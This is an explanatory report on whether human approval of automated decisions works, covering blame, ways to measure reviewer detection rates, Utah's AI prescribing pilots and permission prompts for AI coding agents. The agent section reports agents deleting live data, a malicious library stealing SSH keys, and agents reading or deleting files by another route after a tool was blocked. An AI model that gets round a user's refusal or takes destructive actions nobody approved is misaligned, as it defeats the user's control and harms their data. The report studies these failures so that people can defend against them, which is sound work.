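Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The system includes people and institutions as well as the machine. Suppose the man in the earlier target file delivers pump parts for the water company, which is a reason not to attack him. The process tracks that reason if evidence of his job would stop the strike, whether the software, an analyst or the approver noticed it. If nobody would look at the evidence, or a superior would reverse a refusal, the process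 fails the condition even if a person clicked "approve".

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who helps design or use the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

An arrangement can meet one condition without the other. A well-informed commander might accept full responsibility for a process that ignores evidence that a person is a civilian. Software might also respond reliably to such evidence even though nobody in the army understands how it works or expects to be held responsible for it.

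The tracking condition is close to this report's definition of meaningful oversight, since both concern whether the outcome changes when the proposal is wrong. But it does not specify how reliably the process must respond, so it cannot be used to decide whether a detection rate of 80% is enough. One informed designer could satisfy the tracing condition even if the approver were powerless, so satisfying it does not show that the person who signed is the right one to blame.

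### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can wrongly fall on an operator who had little control over it. The operator absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling, which made the accident worse. But the panel had not shown them whether the valve was actually closed, which was the information they most needed.

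Operators can also fairly share the blame. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver could have watched the road and braked, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, but federal investigators also criticised its safety procedures and its failure to deal with drivers' complacency. The company had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The driver was careless, but Uber had made that carelessness more likely and more dangerous.

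An approver is especially exposed to this kind of blame because their signature is easy to find, while the people who set the threshold or the daily volume may not appear in the file.

### Can a powerless approver be answerable?

The argument that such blame is unfair has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they could have known of the risk and could have done something to prevent it.
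2. Some approvers could not have known that a proposal was wrong, or could not have stopped it.
3. These approvers are not to blame for the harm.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1969) raised a well-known objection to the requirement that a person could have prevented the harm to be held responsible for it. Suppose an approver recognises a civilian in the file and approves the strike anyway, unaware that a superior would have reversed any refusal. The approver could not have saved the civilian but still acted wrongly. The requirement therefore needs qualifying, because powerlessness excuses people only if it helps explain why they approved. Someone who gave up after several refusals were reversed has a far better excuse than someone who never wanted to refuse.

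Whether the approver could have known about an error is also hard to settle. Someone who had the evidence and chose not to open it is at fault for not knowing. Someone who agreed to approve 14,400 proposals a day, knowing that nobody could check them, is also at fault to a degree. Signing a statement that one has reviewed a file without opening it is a further wrong, whatever the file contains. But an approver who studied a file carefully is not at fault in any of these ways if the error lay in proxy features that could not be seen in the file.

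Even if an approver can always refuse by resigning, whether they can fairly be held responsible depends on the consequences they would face for refusing and the harm at stake. Fear of a reprimand may excuse a clerk who lets a small billing error through, but it hardly excuses an officer who knowingly approves a strike on a family. The option to resign also doesn't help people who have no reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

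An approver who made a reasonable effort, but still could not have known the decision was wrong or could not have refused effectively, is not to blame for approving it. They may still be responsible in a weaker sense and have to explain what they saw and did. Investigators need that account, and it is fair to ask for it because asking does not presume fault.

### Whether responsibility passes to others

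When an approver is not to blame for a harm, the blame does not automatically pass to someone else. Some harms are accidents that happen despite everyone's reasonable care. Commanders, deployers and designers are to blame only if they meet the same conditions of knowledge and power as the approver.

Commanders often do bear responsibility for wrong approvals, because they can predict how many errors a list will produce even when nobody can tell which names are wrong. In the earlier illustration, an approver with a detection rate of 5% let through 95 wrong proposals in every 1,000, and may have had no idea which ones they were. But a commander who has seen the list's error rate and the approver's detection rate knows to expect about 95 mistakes, and can slow the pace, add staff or stop using the list. A commander who never asked for those rates could have done so. Responsibility for the predictable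 errors therefore lies mainly with those who could foresee and reduce them.

These commanders may not be criminally liable. Under Additional Protocol I, attacking civilians is a grave breach only if it is wilful, which excludes ordinary negligence. Superiors can be held responsible for failing to prevent their subordinates' breaches, but an approver who made an honest mistake may not have committed a breach. Even where no one is criminally liable, the commander still has a duty to verify targets, and the state is responsible for negligence.

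Outside war, deployers are in much the same position as commanders, because they choose the reviewers and set the reviewers' workload and penalties. The AP holds that responsibility should not lie with the reviewer alone. It cites a warning from the researchers Ben Green and Ben Wagner that reviewers can take the blame for harm caused by bad design or by the choice to use an algorithm at all.

Designers can know how often the software errs in tests, and they decide what the approver sees. They are responsible for a misleading display or for concealing an error rate. They are less responsible if they warned that each case needs 20 minutes and the deployer allowed 20 seconds. The SCHUFA ruling similarly puts legal duties on the company that knows how the score works.

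Sometimes each contribution to a harm is too small or too innocent to justify much blame, but the victims still have a claim. An organisation that profits from a fast process can fairly owe them compensation even if no one proves that a particular employee was at fault.

### Does a named approver still deter carelessness?

A practical reply is that approvers may check more carefully if they know that their names are on the record and that excuses will not help, even if blaming them is occasionally unfair. On this view, when responsibility is spread across several people, each has a reason to assume that someone else has checked.

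Experiments give the reply some support. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and automation bias* that people made fewer automation-related errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But the participants could detect the machine's mistakes by checking other, more reliable information, and accountability gave them a reason to do so.

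Without such evidence, fear of blame can only make approvers refuse more proposals, whether right or wrong. The organisation then loses correct proposals, and the approved ones are no safer.

Fear can also lead approvers to accept the machine's decisions, as it did in the Polish job centres. Approvers can blame the machine if they accept its mistake, but not if they wrongly override it, so naming the approver may increase approvals. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that if an organisation unfairly blames its overseers for a system's failures, they are likely to feel less able to intervene next time.

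Deterrence is a good reason to name approvers and hold them responsible for what they control, such as opening the file, consulting the required sources and reporting doubts. It does not justify blaming them for errors they could not have found. It is also a reason to record who set the threshold, the staffing and the daily volume, because carelessness by those people can affect every proposal on the list.

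## How to measure whether approval works

An organisation can give its approvers time, evidence and authority and still not know how many errors they catch. Most organisations record who approved each proposal and when, but these records do not show which approvals were mistakes.

### Override rates

The override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers refuse or change, is the easiest figure to calculate from these records. A low rate can mean that the machine is excellent or that reviewers aren't paying attention. In every row of this illustrative table, the reviewer refuses 10 of 1,000 proposals, an override rate of 1%.

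| Machine and reviewer | Wrong proposals | Wrong proposals refused | Detection rate | Wrong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine, careful reviewer | 10 | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Poor machine, reviewer who stops only obvious errors | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90 |
| Poor machine, reviewer who refuses at random | 100 | 1 | 1% | 99 |

The override rate is more useful if the organisation knows p, the share of the machine's proposals that are wrong. Reviewers override pd + (1 − p)f of all proposals, where d is the detection rate and f is the false refusal rate. Because f cannot be negative, d is at most the override rate divided by p. If 10% of proposals are known to be wrong and reviewers override 1% of all proposals, they caught at most a tenth of the errors, and fewer if they also refused any correct proposals.

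A higher override rate does not prove that review works. If a machine gets 10% of its decisions wrong, a reviewer who catches every error and one who rejects every tenth proposal without looking could both have an override rate of 10%. A high rate may also mean the machine is not fit for use. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published for EU institutions in May 2026, advises against putting a system into service while it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful results.

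### Inserting known errors

The most direct way to measure the detection rate is to put proposals known to be wrong into the queue and count how many the reviewers refuse. If they refuse 60 of 100, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 69%. If 10% of the machine's real proposals are wrong and the reviewers also refuse 10% of the correct ones, the residual error rate is about 5.8% at the bottom of that interval and 3.7% at the top.

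Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five percentage points would require about 370 inserted errors. Results for individual reviewers are much less certain. A reviewer who catches six of ten inserted errors could have a true detection rate from 31% to 83%, so that score is a poor basis for disciplining them.

For the interval to be accurate, the inserted errors must also be as hard to spot as real ones. Anyone can find two swapped names by comparing documents, but when software wrongly flags a civilian because of weak proxy features, the file contains no visible mistake. Testers can reuse real errors from the past, but only those that somebody found.

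Inserting errors too often can distort the result, because reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare. If testers insert only one per 1,000 proposals to avoid this, they need 100,000 proposals to test 100 errors. A team that reviews 192 proposals a day, as in the earlier example, would need about 520 working days to review them. A small organisation may have to accept a wider interval or a less realistic test.

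Testers also need to measure how often reviewers reject proposals that are known to be correct, because reviewers can reach a high detection rate by rejecting almost everything.

### When a missed test could cause harm

If a reviewer approves an inserted error, it could take effect. A patient might receive a bill because of a made-up denial, or an aircraft might attack a false target. Engineers can program the system to block inserted errors after approval, but the block has to work every time. Reviewers who catch 60% of inserted errors approve 40 out of 100. If the block fails once in 1,000 times, the chance that at least one of those 40 takes effect is about 4%. That risk may be acceptable for parking fines but is far too high for air strikes.

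Reviewers who know that some proposals are tests may mistake a strange but real proposal for one, and colleagues may ignore a genuine warning for the same reason. The EDPS recommends inserting anomalies regularly, but only where this does not affect individuals or make operators perform worse.

An exercise outside the live queue avoids most of these risks. Reviewers work through old or invented cases on their usual screens and at their usual pace, and nothing they approve takes effect. But they know it is an exercise and may concentrate harder. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment described earlier missed far fewer cancers in the session they knew was an experiment. Detection rates from exercises are therefore probably too high. Exercises can still expose a serious problem, because reviewers who miss half the errors in an exercise are unlikely to do better at the end of a busy shift.

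### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another person decides a random sample of the same cases without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. This tests reviewers on the machine's real errors instead of invented ones. The EDPS checklist includes independent checks by more than one person for high-impact decisions. Under the checklist, institutions should also record how often operators agree.

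High agreement between reviewers is weak evidence of accuracy. Two reviewers who each refuse 1% of proposals at random will agree about 98% of the time, and two who approve everything will always agree.

Comparing which errors each reviewer found is more informative. Suppose two people review the same 1,000 proposals, and an investigation confirms that the first stopped 60 wrong proposals and the second stopped 50, including 40 that both stopped. The first reviewer caught 40 of the 50 errors that the second found, which suggests that the first reviewer detects 80% of errors and that there were 60 / 0.8 = 75 errors in total. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

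The method assumes the reviewers miss errors independently. If the files contain another 25 errors that neither reviewer could have found, the true total is 100 and the first reviewer's detection rate is only 60%.

### The spread of review times

Under the EDPS checklist, institutions measure operators' average reaction time, but an average can hide hasty approvals. An organisation can find these by working out the shortest time in which anyone could read the required documents, then counting the approvals that took less. If reading a file takes at least 90 seconds and reviewers approved 300 of 1,000 proposals in under 30 seconds, they did not read those 300 files, even if the average was four minutes.

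Long review times prove little by themselves, but comparing the times for inserted errors that reviewers caught with the times for those they missed can show why they missed them. If reviewers decided quickly on most of the errors they missed, haste is a likely cause. If they spent as long on the errors they missed as on the ones they caught, they may need better evidence or training more than extra time.

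### Reversals on appeal

Appeals can reveal errors with little effort, but the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, ten patients appeal and eight of them win, a reversal rate of 80%. The share of all denials that were wrong could be only 0.8%, if the other 990 were correct, or 80%, if the others were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The insurer can find out which figure is closer to the truth by sending a random sample of the other denials through the same appeal process.

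Some errors never lead to an appeal. People seldom contest a mistake in their favour, and someone killed in a mistaken strike cannot appeal. A low number of appeals may also mean the form is hard to find. The EDPS asks institutions to offer accessible appeals and to use feedback to retrain or update the system. But if appeals are the only feedback, engineers will mostly correct the errors that affect people who know how to complain.

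### Outcome audits

In an outcome audit, auditors check a random sample of past decisions to determine which were right, if possible using evidence the approver did not have. For example, an auditor might phone a claimant or obtain a newer satellite image. The audit should cover refusals as well as approvals, because the detection rate depends on both.

Suppose reviewers approve 900 of 1,000 proposals and refuse 100. Auditors examine all 100 refused proposals and find that 60 were wrong. They also examine 300 of the approved proposals and find 12 errors, or 4%, which suggests about 36 errors among all 900. The reviewers therefore caught 60 of about 96 wrong proposals, a detection rate of about 63%. They also refused 40 of roughly 904 correct proposals, a false refusal rate of 4.4%. Even with 400 audited cases, the detection rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 74%, because the auditors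 checked only a third of the approvals.

Outcome audits come closest to measuring what matters, but sometimes nobody can establish the truth. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Auditors who rely on the same outdated records as the approvers will repeat their mistakes. And if the truth takes a year to emerge, the audit may apply to a version of the software no longer in use.

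The EDPS suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, covering different kinds of outcome. These audits can show whether operators followed the procedure, but auditors usually have to look beyond the log to find out whether the operators were right.

### Checklists and compliance tests

Regulators face the same problem when they check whether an organisation complies with a rule such as Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective oversight but sets no minimum detection rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests.

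An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This takes few resources but does not establish that the overseer would press the button at the right moment. An empirical test can instead examine what the law is meant to achieve. Overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers measure whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

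Empirical tests also have practical problems. They need specialists who can design experiments with people, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is unclear how often to repeat them after the software or the staff change. Some requirements, such as fairness, have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once. But Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always justify its choices afterwards.

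One suggestion is to combine a checklist with an empirical test, for instance by running the test when the checklist gives unclear results. This would save money, but it could miss the most deceptive cases, such as an office that clearly meets every item on the checklist but whose reviewers catch only one error in ten. It would be safer to decide whether to test based on how much harm a missed error could do, and to always test the reviewers where that harm is serious.

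The EDPS describes its checklist as a self-assessment tool that is not designed for formal compliance checks. It goes further than the simple checklists that Langer and colleagues criticise, because several of its items involve measurement. Under the checklist, institutions should define indicators such as the error detection rate and override frequency, report them to management, and periodically test how operators decide without the system's help. Comparing those results with assisted decisions can show whether operators still have the skill to notice the system's mistakes. Institutions should also set a maximum workload per shift and review the oversight procedure whenever the system changes.

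But the checklist sets no pass marks. An institution could truthfully tick the box for indicators even if its detection rate was 10%, so an outsider should also ask for the figures.

### Utah's staged review of prescriptions

Utah is trying to use such figures to decide when doctors can review less. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which software prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients answer questions and scan their faces, and the software chooses from a short list of low-risk topical treatments, such as creams.

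The pilot reduces human review in stages. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, at first two independent physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. Later the software issues prescriptions itself, and physicians review them afterwards each week. Eventually, physicians check a monthly sample of at least 10%, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement.

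According to the company's description in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), prior approval ends at 100 patients and full review after the fact ends at up to 500. Other accounts differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes approval of the first prescriptions by a single physician, followed by daily reviews and then a weekly sample. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the roughly 500 patients come after the first 100.

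The software can move to less review only with at least 95% agreement with physicians and written approval from the state. The company says there must also be no serious adverse events, and the state says there must be no missed "hard stops", which are rules that block unsuitable patients, such as minors and people who are pregnant.

The agreement requirement has the same weakness as an override rate, since 95% agreement means physicians objected to 5% of the prescriptions. They review prescriptions the software has already written, so automation bias could raise agreement. Nolla's chief medical adviser also belongs to the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. The company reported agreement above 96% before the launch. Agreement would be more convincing if some physicians chose a treatment before seeing the software's choice. Even then, 95 agreements in 100 cases would be compatible with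 a true disagreement rate of about 2% to 11%.

In an earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions, the agreement rate depends heavily on how agreement is counted. When the software recommended a renewal, at least one of two physicians agreed in 97% of cases, according to Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives an agreement rate of 91%. If that is the average for individual physicians in the same cases, both physicians agreed with the software only about 85% of the time. The company's physicians supplied the data, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

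In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the Doctronic pilot to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) refused, arguing that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. The letter includes no estimate of how many wrong renewals those physicians would catch. It does, sensibly, call for each disagreement to be analysed and scored for risk. None of the disagreements reported in roughly the first three months scored above "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

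### Does a clean record justify less review?

Suppose the physicians find no errors in Nolla's first 100 patients. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^100. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the upper 95% bound on the error rate is about 3%. As a rule of thumb, the bound is three divided by the number of cases, so after 500 patients without an error it is about 0.6%.

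These bounds assume that the physicians notice every error. If they catch only 60%, the bounds rise to about 5% and 1%. An organisation therefore needs to know its reviewers' detection rate before it can treat a clean record as evidence about the machine.

A clean record is also weak evidence about rare harms. If the software made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing none would be 90% in the first 100 patients and 61% in the first 500. A clean record doesn't show whether people could deliberately trick the software, either. The Utah Office of AI Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents in the Doctronic pilot, but outside testers found potential weaknesses when they attacked the system.

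Errors may also be concentrated in one group of cases. The Doctronic pilot could originally move to less review after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state changed this to 250 for each group of medications. If 250 error-free prescriptions were spread evenly over ten groups, the upper bound on each group's error rate would be about 11%, compared with 1.2% if all 250 were in one group. The software used for Nolla's patients analyses photographs, so its accuracy could vary with skin tone. If there were no errors among ten patients with a particular skin tone, the upper bound for that group would still be 26%.

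For mild acne, it is still reasonable to stop requiring approval in advance after 100 clean cases. At an error rate of 3%, about 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a wrong prescription, and a physician could correct most of these within about a week, before a cream did much harm. Reviewing every case afterwards takes physicians about as much time as approving it beforehand, so the main benefit is that patients do not have to wait. The state continues to collect evidence on every case.

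The later move to a 10% sample saves much more work but is harder to justify. If the software treats 200 patients a month, physicians will check 20 of them at random. If it makes an error with 1% of patients, the sample has about an 18% chance of including any errors. Utah has other safeguards. Physicians review all reported adverse events, outside auditors examine the software's decisions, and a critical failure returns it to full review. But patients may not report a treatment that is merely ineffective, so this kind of error could continue for months.

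The case for less review is weaker when a decision is complex or hard to reverse. The American College of Physicians objects to letting AI renew prescriptions without a physician's review at the time, because a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. In war, even an error rate of 0.6%, the upper bound after 500 cases without an error, would be far too high. It would mean 78 mistaken strikes in a campaign of 13,000 targets, and a review a week later could not prevent them.

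## Approving the actions of AI agents

A coding agent's actions are usually easier to reverse than an air strike, but there are far more of them. An agent may run hundreds of commands in one session on the user's computer, with the user's access rights. Before each command, the program that runs the agent can show the user a permission prompt, which asks for approval. The user who answers these prompts also set the task and wants it finished.

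### One coding session

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to add a payment library (ready-made code from another company) and check that the shop still works. The agent edits some files and proposes the command "cargo build", which turns the code into a working program. The prompt shows those two words, with options to approve or refuse. The owner, who has run this command hundreds of times, approves it.

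The command's effects depend on files that the prompt does not show, because a build can also run scripts that come with the libraries. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a malicious library's script reads the user's SSH key, a secret file that gives access to other computers, and changes the user's command-line settings. The prompt looks the same with or without the malicious library, so the owner cannot detect it by reading the prompt. Similarly, the command "python3 setup.py" runs whatever setup.py contains at that moment, and the agent may have just rewritten that file.

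Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm together, even with no attacker involved. Suppose the shop's tests fail because of old orders in the test database. The agent asks to read the configuration file to find the database's address, then to write a script that empties the database before each test, and then to run the tests. These are normal requests, and the owner approves all three. But the configuration file contains the address of the live database, so when the tests run, the script deletes every customer's order, which nobody approved.

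Anthropic keeps a log of such incidents among its own staff. In one example adapted from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

### What 290 reports of damage have in common

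Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that misused their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and the rest point out a weakness. Among the confirmed harms and attacks, 42% affected files outside the project the agent was working on. Where the reports mention recovery, 31% of the cases were easy to repair and 29% took substantial effort. In the other 40%, the user permanently lost data or the agent did something irreversible, such as leaking a password.

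The way users reviewed requests contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the user saw a prompt that did not make clear what the command would do. The second problem can lead to the first, because people who have to answer hundreds of uninformative prompts have a good reason to switch them off.

A user's refusal did not always stop an agent, either. When their built-in tool for reading a file was blocked, some agents read the same file with an ordinary system command. Software that blocks "rm", the usual command for deleting files, does not stop an agent from deleting them with a short Python program. In these cases the user had formal authority over one method the agent could use, but not over the result.

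These reports cannot show how often agents cause damage, because people post when an agent wipes a drive but not when nothing goes wrong. They probably also understate harm that users don't notice. Users noticed the damage immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness is known, but someone who never notices a stolen key can't report it. Security researchers contributed the cases in which the victim remained unaware.

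### How people answer permission prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Like any override rate, this figure does not measure how many of the approved commands were wrong, and most were probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans that the same product asks them to approve. The gap suggests that they are willing to refuse when they understand what they are being shown. It does not prove that they read plans more carefully, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a command does, including matters of taste.

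Many users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an Anthropic study, found that new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (study text reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026). In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners similarly said they supervised an agent less as their confidence in it grew, and varied their attention with the risk, the complexity of the task and the time pressure.

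Some users write rules that approve certain commands in advance, and these rules can be broader than they look. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of the company's users let its coding agent, Codex, run any command that began with "python". Such a rule lets the agent do almost anything, because almost any action can be carried out by a Python program.

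None of these figures measures a detection rate, because that requires commands known to be dangerous. One estimate comes from a browser game in which players have 60 seconds to approve or refuse as many of an agent's commands as they can, some routine and some threatening. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the game's author analysed more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions on the website scalex.dev. The average player approved about a third of the threats. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

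Players missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one to erase the whole disk, but 35% of attempts to read private files such as stored passwords. The threat they missed most often was "npm run analyze", which 65% approved. This command runs a script that the project has saved under the name "analyze", and the game displayed the script just above the prompt, including the part that sent data to an outside address. The information players needed was on the screen, but most either did not read it or did not recognise the danger. Players also wrongly blocked a routine command for clearing out old build files 45% of the time.

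A one-minute game could overstate or understate how many threats reviewers miss in a working day. The time limit encourages haste, but players know they are looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands are threatening. Real threats are much rarer, which tends to make reviewers miss more of them.

In a test closer to ordinary work, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through an outside company for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automated check that has since replaced most prompts in Claude Code blocked the same command in 937 cases (89%).

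The testers' detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan's fatigue model assumes a similar decline, although it starts with a reviewer who catches everything. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. The testers also had little to lose and were working on code that was not their own. Anthropic, which sells the automated alternative, has an interest in the result. Even so, a real user would have to do several times better than these testers for a prompt to be a strong safeguard.

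By the published counts, the testers would also have added little to the automated check. The check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped six of those. If a refusal by either had been enough to block a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

A low detection rate matters more in a long session. If each of n actions is wrong with probability p, and the approver catches a share d of the wrong ones, then:

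chance that at least one wrong action goes through = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

Suppose that 0.5% of actions are wrong, errors are independent and a session has 100 actions. With no review, the chance that at least one wrong action gets through is 39%. It falls to 35% with the testers' detection rate and to about 5% with the automated check's.

### Seeing more of the agent's work

A single command may not give the user enough information to judge an agent's action. The evidence so far suggests that showing more of the agent's work helps people in some ways but does not reliably help them find errors.

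Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents that operated live websites for them. They compared four strategies that differed in how much the user delegated and how closely the user was involved. The strategy affected how often users faced a problematic action more reliably than whether they could correct one. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve users' success at stopping such actions as much, even when the actions were visible. Interviews suggested this was partly because users had to recognise that a moment called for their judgment before they would use the controls they had.

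Changes to the display have had a similarly mixed effect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lists its steps. In the first, employees of a large technology company supervised three tasks at once. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 ended with a wrong result. In the hardest task, calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of 12 attempts gave a wrong result.

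The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a list of the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. Steps that look sensible can therefore reassure a reviewer even when one of them went wrong.

The third study tested a new interface that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations (a measure of how much people normally vary), but their accuracy improved by only 0.18, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When people missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85. The study had 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The rise in confidence is still a reason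 not to judge an interface by how well its users think they are doing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which planted defects in programming tasks, accordingly measures separately how well people think they checked the agent's work, what they did to check it, and whether they fixed the defect.

Users can rarely read everything that AI agents write. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a test in which five cooperating agents worked out which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. A person could answer this question with an atlas and a list of presidents, but the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a user would need half an hour to read them.

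A reviewer who checks only an agent's answer can miss an important error. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging the speeds of each fly and then of the group. The agent's results fell within the accepted range, so it would have passed. When the team checked its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average. With different flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

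The laboratory's lead researcher also showed that a check can be quick if it targets the right thing. For a task about how flies walk, he plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the two lines did not alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check takes seconds and requires no reading of logs, but the reviewer has to know how flies walk. It can also miss errors. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

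### Six remedies compared

Developers and researchers have proposed several alternatives to approving every action. The table compares what each does for the user's time, information and authority.

| Remedy | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | Fewer decisions, with more time for each | Shows how the steps fit together, but not their effects | The user can change the approach before work begins |
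| Escalation by risk | More time for the actions that reach the user | No improvement by itself | The user keeps a veto over the riskiest actions |
| Limited permissions | Fewer requests | No improvement | Limits hold when nobody is watching |
| Reversible actions | The user can decide after the work is done | Shows what actually changed | A refusal can still undo the action |
| Automated review | Far fewer requests | No improvement unless the user sees the reasons | Software makes most of the refusals |
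| Interruption | The user has to react before the harm occurs | Depends on what the user can see | The user can stop the agent but not undo its work |

Plan approval would help protect the shop's database if the plan mentioned emptying it, because the owner could then ask which database the agent meant. If the plan only listed "run the tests", the owner would learn no more than from the prompt. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. That trust is risky because agents revise their plans when they meet obstacles. Reviewing a plan is a good way to settle what the user wants, but approving it should not count as approving every action that follows.

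Escalation by risk reserves the user's attention for the actions most likely to do harm. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests deciding explicitly how to supervise each kind of consequential action, such as transferring money, deleting data, handling passwords, changing permissions and sending messages. But risk often depends on context. Running the shop's tests, for example, would look low-risk under any general rule. *CURA* (2026) proposes an alarm that adds up warning signs over a whole run instead of judging each action alone, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Such an alarm is better suited to gradual harm than to a single mistaken address.

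Limited permissions do not depend on anyone's judgment at the time. By default, Codex has no network access and can usually change only the files in the current project, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Without network access, the agent could not have reached the shop's live database if it was on another computer, and the malicious library could not have sent the SSH key to anyone. But legitimate work sometimes needs to cross these limits, and people who find them too strict remove them. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user turned off a protection against deletion so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

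Who writes the limits also matters. In the experiment mentioned earlier, users who wrote their own rules in advance blocked less overreach than those who approved each action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* gave every participant the same 18 actions, 11 that the task required and seven that went too far. In real work the mix would change with every task, which makes good rules harder to write. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) all accepted that agents need constraints, but some used a setup someone else had made. It is probably better for an organisation's security staff to set strict defaults and let users request exceptions.

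When an agent's actions are reversible, the user can judge their effects instead of the commands that cause them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The user sees a list of the changed files and can reject the changes before they affect the originals. The agent can also inspect and undo the effects of each command. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage remained in the separate area, where a user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and asked the user fewer questions.

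This is the only remedy in the table that improves all three conditions, but it works only for changes that the system can hold back. Nobody can make a stolen key secret again, so YoloFS blocks access to sensitive files until the user allows it. YoloFS covers only files, so it would not have restored orders deleted from a database on another computer. It also does not guarantee that anyone examines the final list of changes, and a user who accepts 300 changed files with one click has only postponed the approval.

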